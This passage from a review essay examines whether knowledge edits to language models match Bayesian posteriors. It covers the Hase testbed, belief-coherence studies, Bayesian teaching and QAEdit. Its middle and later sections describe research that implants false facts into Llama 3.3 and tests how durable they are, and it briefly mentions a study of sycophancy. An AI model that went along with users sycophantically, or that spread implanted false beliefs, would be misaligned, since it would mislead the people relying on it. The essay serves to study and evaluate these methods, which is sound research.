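| 0.63 (does not change) | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The first model is perfectly consistent but far from what the corpus supports. The second has the right answer, but not by conditioning on its earlier beliefs. The third nearly passes the consistency test without updating, because it had never learned that Princeton graduates are unlikely to be architects. Betz and Richardson reduce this problem by concentrating on sentences for which E should make a large difference to the model.

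The two kinds of target are more informative together. If b is the edited model's credence, s is its own earlier conditional credence and r is the reference model's posterior, then

$$b - r = (b - s) + (s - r)$$

The first part is the failure to carry the edit through, and the second is an error that existed before the edit. In the 2024 experiment, edits almost never changed the downstream answer. We can't tell whether the editor failed to use a dependency the model had learned, or whether the model had memorised each person's occupation without learning the dependency. Measuring s, by stating the new school in the prompt before the occupation question, would help distinguish these explanations.

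A model's own prior can also be a defective target. Betz and Richardson found that when a model strongly disbelieved a sentence, showing it premises that entailed the sentence raised its credence, but often not close to 1. New evidence that contradicts the shared ranking entails many sentences that the model strongly disbelieves. A target taken from the prior could therefore be well below 1 for a sentence that follows with certainty.

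Credences measured separately may be inconsistent with each other. If a model assigns a claim a prior of 0.6, and assigns some evidence a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 overall, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 1.35. *BASIL* (2025), which uses a model's own credences to study sycophancy (the tendency to go along with users), limits its computed posteriors to between 0 and 1, but this does not make the underlying credences coherent.

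### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, also took the target from the model itself, but presented the evidence in the prompt. They compared pairs of competing claims, c₁ and c₂, before and after a piece of evidence x. By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio:

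$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides of Bayes' rule over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation history. The prior, likelihood and posterior probabilities all come from the model, with separate runs for each.

Larger models did better. The coefficient was 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all models, the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

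A high coefficient does not mean the updates are the right size. A model that always changed its log odds by 40% of the correct amount would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which would be 1 if the updates were correct. It was below 1 for every model, and 0.482 for the larger Qwen model. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3, so a credence of 50% rises to about 75% instead of 91%. They could not explain why the models updated too little, but they suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were. The study covered only models without instruction tuning, with up to about 15 billion parameters.

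*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same type of coefficient to language models playing games with hidden information. The models' updates were approximately Bayesian at first but got worse over longer interactions.

### When departing from Bayes' rule helps

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured the "information processing gap", which is how far a model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. According to Filbry and colleagues, the Bayesian target is the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses.

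Some ways of presenting the evidence produced almost exact Bayesian updates, while others produced updates based on a learned heuristic. Chen and colleagues found that the heuristic updates often gave better results on the actual tasks than exact Bayesian ones. They attribute this to the models' probabilistic beliefs being misspecified, meaning they don't match how the world works.

Suppose a doctor is considering two equally likely diagnoses, and the patient has a symptom that is twice as common with the first as with the second. The correct posterior probability of the first diagnosis is 2/3. If a language model wrongly treats the symptom as 20 times as common, exact Bayesian updating gives 20/21, or about 95%. A cruder rule that gives 70% is inconsistent with the model's own probabilities but much closer to the correct answer.

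*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* gives a related reason to expect this. Bayesian inference is the best strategy for prompts like those in the training data, but generally not for unfamiliar ones, because the model's assumptions no longer fit.

A serious objection to using a model's own prior as the only standard for edits is that also correcting a false belief about how two facts are related would worsen an edit's score. An outside reference model with wrong assumptions could cause the same problem, but experimenters can at least inspect those assumptions and compare them with the program that generated the data.

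### Problems with a known answer in the prompt

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then finds out which one the simulated user prefers. Each user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Because there are only 624 possible users, a program can start with a uniform prior over them and calculate the exact posterior after each choice. Qiu and colleagues call this program the Bayesian Assistant.

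They then trained three of the models in two ways. In Bayesian teaching, a model learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. In oracle teaching, it learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five, where guessing would give 33%.

| | Original model | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
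|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. Even an ideal reasoner is often wrong on this task, because a few choices don't fully reveal what someone wants. Training language models to copy the Assistant's educated guesses worked better than training them to copy the right answers, and the skill carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

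A model can choose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant without having the same credences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the Gemma models. The model with Bayesian teaching chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model with oracle teaching. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity indicated that the model with Bayesian teaching also had beliefs about users that were closer to the exact posterior. But both models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian Assistant did.

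Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The benchmark has four settings, two of which have an exact posterior. In the simplest, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin and predicts the next one. If h of the first t flips are heads, the correct probability of heads is

$$\frac{1 + h}{2 + t}$$

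After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, the target probability of heads is 16/22, or about 0.73. The formula starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome, like the school counts in the testbed. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The other setting with an exact posterior is closer to propagation. A model sees 50 movie ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types, and must infer the type and predict the user's rating of another movie. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably lead to better predictions. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark, because the exact calculation uses each type's full rating distribution, while the prompt gives only averages. Samanta and colleagues therefore treat their posterior as an upper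 bound.

These results come from models without extended reasoning, and newer systems can do much better. Filbry and colleagues invented ProteinWorld, in which a model classifies fictional proteins from experimental results. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models calculated the correct posterior exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations. With tools for running code, the reasoning models could also approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

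All of these tests measure reasoning over evidence in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues change the weights, but only to teach a general skill, and the evidence about each user still comes from the conversation. A model that calculates a perfect posterior from ten observations in its prompt may still give someone's old occupation after an edit to its weights changes that person's school, because the question doesn't mention the change. The results are more relevant to in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt.

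### Weight edits on fully synthetic data

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, edited the weights of models they had trained from scratch on invented facts. Subjects, relations and objects are numbers instead of real names or words, and each kind has its own tokens, so two unrelated facts can't accidentally share a token. They compared ROME, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 31 million parameters. For the fine-tuning methods, they repeated each new fact 250 times and mixed in facts that should stay the same.

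In one experiment, two properties were either both 0 or both 1 for every subject, and the trained model was 98% accurate. Editing the first property with ROME succeeded every time, and the second changed to match in 90% of cases. But when Iofinova and Alistarh used full fine-tuning for a larger edit, training the model to give every subject the same value for the first property, the second stayed almost unchanged.

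Another experiment used nested facts, equivalent to "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer should change where she lives, but it practically never did. The model had probably memorised each place of residence separately instead of learning the rule that people live where their employer is located. It could store facts about only 80,000 subjects in this form, compared with 120,000 when the facts were independent, even though a model that used the rule would have needed very little extra space for the places of residence.

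The difference between 90% and almost 0 suggests that propagation depends heavily on how a model stored the relationship during training, not just on the editing method. Editors are also harder to compare across benchmarks as a result, since a method may do well on one kind of dependency and fail on another.

*Behemoth* does not compute a posterior. All its dependencies are certain, and it counts an edit as successful if the model's most probable answer is the desired one. Iofinova and Alistarh could add a simple test of probabilities without a Bayesian model. A model should give the same credence to two properties that always match, so if it is 95% sure of the first, it should be 95% sure of the second.

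Weaker correlations would require a reference model. Suppose the two properties matched for only 80% of subjects, and an edit changed the first property of a subject whose second property also appears in the training text. The correlation favours changing the second property too, while the training text favours keeping its old value. The right balance depends on how the reference model combines this evidence.

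As of October 2026, Hase and colleagues' testbed appears to be the only published test that edits a language model's weights and compares the result with a posterior computed outside the model, though there may be a less prominent one.

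## What a test of this kind can and cannot validate

When an edited model gives a wrong answer about a real person, researchers usually can't find out everything its training data contained about that person. In the testbed, they generated the whole corpus, so they can count how many sentences say that Grace Stone Coates attended each school, and how often graduates of each school have each occupation.

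The design also provides a graded label for every uncertain consequence and makes comparisons repeatable. Hase and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can regenerate the corpus, train a model, apply a new editor and score it against the same posterior. If one editor ends up closer to the posterior than another, the gap can't be due to annotators or differences in training data. But this ranking applies only to the chosen reference model, and a different one might reverse it.

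Knowing what a model has read is not the same as knowing what it has learned, which makes a failed edit hard to interpret.

### Three explanations for a failed edit

Hase and colleagues list three possible reasons why edits to language models fail to generalise. The editing method may be inadequate, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may only be reproducing its training text, in which case consistency is not its task. They acknowledge that this ambiguity makes the limitations of editing methods difficult to diagnose.

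Three things could explain why Coates remained a Hollywood producer after the edit to her place of study. The editor may have changed only the words that follow "Grace Stone Coates educated at". The model may never have learned that occupations depend on schools. Or it may have learned this but still rely on the corpus sentences that call her a producer. The edit did not contradict those sentences, so a model that repeats them is predicting the corpus correctly.

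Hase and colleagues also question whether this type of editing could make even a more capable model revise its beliefs properly. Models learn from static text, and the human ratings used in later training are static too. Neither requires a model to adjust its old beliefs to a new fact, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of next-token prediction to make it do so. As some evidence to the contrary, they mention that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from data that has proved informative than from noisy data.

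### Controls that would separate the explanations

A useful control is to test the unedited model on people whose school appears in the corpus but whose occupation does not. Suppose all ten education sentences about Lena Marsh, another invented person, name Northgate, and the corpus never mentions her work. If 70% of the occupation sentences about Northgate graduates contain "architect", compared with 5% of all occupation sentences, a model that has learned how occupation depends on school should give "architect" a probability near 0.70 for her. A model that gives 0.05 has learned only how common architects are overall.

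The existing corpus almost certainly contains such people, because subjects have only about two facts each and the generator writes only about relations that Wikidata records for them. Experimenters could therefore run this check without training a new model, as long as they choose schools with many graduates. The check is harder than one that states the school in the prompt, because the model has to recall the school from its weights and then apply the dependency. An edit that changes only the stored school can't propagate unless the model can do both.

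The other control is to train a new model on the original corpus with the edit request added as many times as its edit weight specifies. This model would be based on the same evidence as the reference model, without using an editor. If it also kept the old occupation, even an editor that perfectly imitated retraining would fail the test.

Training takes about a day on one GPU, so a separate run for each of the 5,000 requests would be impractical. But a single run could include many requests about different people, with the reference model updated on the same set. At the 227 observations in the earlier example, 500 requests would add 113,500 sentences to the 1 million basic sentences in the corpus. (The real weights may be much larger, because they grow with the number of possible objects.)

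The two controls together would narrow down the cause:

| Unedited model predicts unseen occupations? | Retrained model gives the new occupation? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The editing method failed |
| Yes | No | The model relies on the old sentences about the person more than on the dependency |
| No | No | The model never learned to use the dependency |
| No | Yes | The added sentences taught the model something that the original corpus had not |

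If the unedited model passes and the retrained one fails, the target would also need re-examining, because the reference model ignores the person's own occupation sentences once the school is certain. A language model is still trained on all of those sentences, and nothing in the corpus indicates that they no longer apply.

Hase and colleagues report neither control in the June 2024 version of their paper. They drew all their test subjects from the training corpus and did not retrain a model on the edit requests. They report that the model had memorised over 90% of the facts and that edits barely affected facts about other people, so neither poor memorisation nor widespread damage explains the result. The logical coherence scores were already poor before editing, so the editor can't have caused that problem.

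A test of logical coherence needs a different control. Hofweber and colleagues point out that developers often train a model on contradictory text and then tune it to be truthful. If such a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have correctly learned the contradictions in its training text. They suggest controlling the consistency of that text, because if a model were trained only on consistent text, any contradictions it produced would be failures of the model.

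They present the testbed as a step in this direction, and say that the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in its training data. The June 2024 results offer little support for this, because they come from a single corpus with one noise setting. The model's probabilities for basic facts were also off by about 0.24 on average before any edit, and the model was not tuned for truthfulness. A proper test would need several corpora with different amounts of noise, and a tuned model for each.

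### From a small model to large ones

Suppose someone wants to conclude from the testbed that an editor will leave large pretrained models with the wrong credences. The argument needs four premises:

1. The editor caused the failure in the small model.
2. The editor would work in much the same way on a large model.
3. After an edit to a large model, each related fact has a correct credence.
4. A calculation like the one in the testbed would give that credence.

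Without the controls, the first premise is unproven. The last two run into difficulties with priors, contradictions and dependencies.

The experimenters choose the reference model's prior in the testbed, but nobody chose or has fully described the prior of a large language model. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's relevant background beliefs, for instance by prompting, to see whether a surprising conclusion comes from faulty revision or from unusual starting assumptions. Even a single edit could require measuring a great many beliefs.

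The contradictions in real text also differ from the noise in the testbed, where false sentences are random and always in the minority, so counting sentences gives the right answer. On the internet, many people repeat the same mistake. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the language models of the time usually gave wrong answers, and the larger ones did so more often. A reference model that counted sentences from the web would make the same errors.

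Real facts have no fixed dependency graph. A real person's occupation may depend on their school, their parents, where they live and much else, and how much each factor matters varies from person to person.

For some edits, nobody can work out the consequences. Hase and colleagues consider an edit stating that the moon is made of cheese, which leaves unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. They would like to test edits to such central beliefs because these are the hardest to change, but they have no standard for judging the results. The edits in the testbed concern peripheral facts, such as where one person studied.

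Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Believe It or Not* by stipulating the consequences. Before training a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where this was true. Such a description can settle, for example, whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

One reply to all these difficulties is that the testbed doesn't have to resemble the real world. If an editing method can't carry a change across one known dependency in a world with only five, we have little reason to trust it where dependencies are numerous and unknown.

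This reply assumes that a simpler world makes the task easier for the model. But the model is also small, and Hase and colleagues say that it lacks some basic logical abilities that larger models have. They think edits to a larger model might match the posterior better. If so, an editor could fail in the testbed but work well elsewhere. The reply is convincing only if the controls show that the small model could have made the inference.

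Slocum and colleagues' results from a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, are mixed evidence for the reply. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, as ROME does, performed poorly on indirect consequences in this model too, so a large model is not enough to make every editor work. But synthetic document finetuning often succeeded in the same model, and it used LoRA, like the 2024 experiment. It trained on 40,000 generated documents about one false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents, whereas the 2024 experiment trained on a single sentence. The failure in the testbed is therefore evidence against brief training on one sentence, not against LoRA in general. Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that document training works better in larger models, which fits Hase and colleagues' prediction.

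An editor could also score well in the testbed without any general ability to find the consequences of an edit. One that trains a second network, for example, could learn the five pairs of relations from practice edits, and then change people's occupations whenever their school changes. Experimenters could check for this by leaving one of the pairs out of the practice edits.

### Whether a Bayesian norm applies at all

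Even an accurate posterior could be the wrong target if language models are not the kind of thing that should have coherent beliefs. Andreas argues that a model trained on text by people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual authors it simulates in a given context have beliefs.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity partway through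 an article, with 98% accuracy. The network had no consistent view overall, but it had learned to imitate authors who did.

On this account, an edit request is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose beliefs should change, and it may also be evidence about its author. Take a text claiming that rutabagas are sentient, one of Andreas's examples. To continue it well, a model has to predict what else its author believes. If people who think this also tend to think that crystals cure illness, the model should raise its probability for that claim too. But someone with good evidence that rutabagas are sentient would have no reason to change their mind about crystals. Both responses can follow Bayes' theorem exactly, since the first is an inference about the author and the second is about the world.

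The testbed can't show whether an edit changed one author's beliefs or everyone's, because its corpus has no authors. The generator draws each sentence at random, so a single document can name two schools for the same person. Experimenters could instead assign each document to one of several authors with consistent beliefs, then test the edit in documents by each author.

Hofweber and colleagues agree that models trained only to predict text need not be coherent. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake if they aren't one. The internal states of a text predictor may represent the world, but they are defective only if they lead to poor predictions of text. Training for truthfulness gives these states a new purpose, so they can become beliefs.

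For models that aim at truth, they use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, where tv(pᵢ) is 1 if the claim pᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, and cr(pᵢ) is the credence in it:

$$\text{BR}(\text{cr}) = \sum_i \bigl(\text{tv}(p_i) - \text{cr}(p_i)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Its total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.50, in either case. Joyce proved that any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

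The disagreement is therefore over models tuned for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Hase and colleagues add that nobody knows how far current tuning gives a model its own beliefs rather than those of the authors it simulates. The TruthfulQA results that Andreas describes are consistent with simulation. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, though neither prompt contained any information about the questions.

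Hofweber and colleagues don't treat Bayesian updating as a norm that edits must follow, even for truthful models. Updating is a response to evidence, and they argue that it is unclear what would count as evidence for today's language models. An edit is a change that someone makes to the model from outside. The edited model's beliefs should be coherent, but they don't have to result from conditioning.

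Coherence alone permits many different responses to the same edit. In the Princeton example, the target for "architect" falls from 0.63 to 0.129. Suppose an edited model gives Princeton a probability of 0.95 but leaves "architect" at 0.63. These credences are coherent if the model's credence that this person is an architect, given that they went to Princeton, is now between 0.61 and 0.66. That conditional credence was 0.10 before the edit, so the change violates rigidity without violating any law of probability.

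By this standard, leaving the occupations unchanged in the 2024 experiment would not necessarily be irrational, even if the model aimed at truth. Developers may still want edits to preserve the link between school and occupation, but coherence doesn't require them to.

### What tests on natural models add

The testbed measures a probability in one fixed sentence form. A model could give the right probability there and still abandon the belief when someone challenges it, or ignore it in a practical task. Slocum and colleagues tested for these failures by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The practical tasks for that fact included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the model's beliefs, they told it that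 its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the implanted fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns.

A persuasive prompt was enough to make the model use the false fact in practical tasks and estimates, but the model often gave it up under pressure. The testbed applies no such pressure, so it couldn't distinguish such shallow acceptance from a lasting change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly reports that combining prompting with document training worked better than a prompt alone but did not produce beliefs that withstood repeated challenges.

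Ordinary document training gave more durable results, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single probability can't represent a belief that depends this much on context.

Unlike the testbed, these tests have no correct degree of belief. Slocum and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false fact better than the true one. Nobody knows how much more a bakery should spend on maintenance if it bakes at 450°F, so a model that greatly overestimated the difference could still pass. The descriptions used to produce the training documents also included possible implications of the false facts, so the model may have learned some of the consequences from the documents instead of inferring them.

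Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, studied the more basic question of whether editors can correct a model's real mistakes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard datasets, and tested each model on the questions it originally got wrong. For Llama-2-7b-chat, six editors averaged 96.8% with the usual scoring but 38.5% under more realistic conditions, where scores ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

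Average success across the models also fell on CounterFact, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so harder questions were not the main reason for the drop. Much of it came from removing teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing adds the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in one pass. The model is therefore given the correct earlier tokens even where it would have produced the wrong ones, and it never has to end the answer itself.

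Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each scoring choice on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row below adds one change to the previous row. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and WISE, like GRACE, adds a memory module.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
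| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change had the largest effect. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating a name over and over or adding something false. Some of these failures have more to do with the form of the answer than with whether the model had learned the new fact, so the 38.5% may understate how often the edit changed what the model had stored. Users would still receive a bad answer in these cases.

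The testbed's probability scores avoid part of this problem. Suppose the name of an object has three tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.20 and ranks a different token higher, but gives each of the other two a probability of 0.95 when the correct tokens precede it. With teacher forcing, the model gets two of the three tokens right and scores 67%. The probability of the whole name is 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.18, which reflects the likely error on the first token.

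In other respects, the testbed is as lenient as the evaluations that Yang and colleagues criticise. It tests each edited fact with the same prompt used to make the edit and adds no instructions or other context, so the 100% accuracy on edited facts doesn't show that the edits would work in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues did not test the consequences of edits, so their results can't show how well successful edits propagate.

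After 1,000 edits in a row, success on QAEdit under realistic conditions averaged 9.3% across editors and models. FT-M did best, at 40.5%. In a smaller test with MEMIT, later batches of edits quickly disrupted the earlier ones. The 2024 results don't cover accumulated edits, because the reference model started afresh for each test case.
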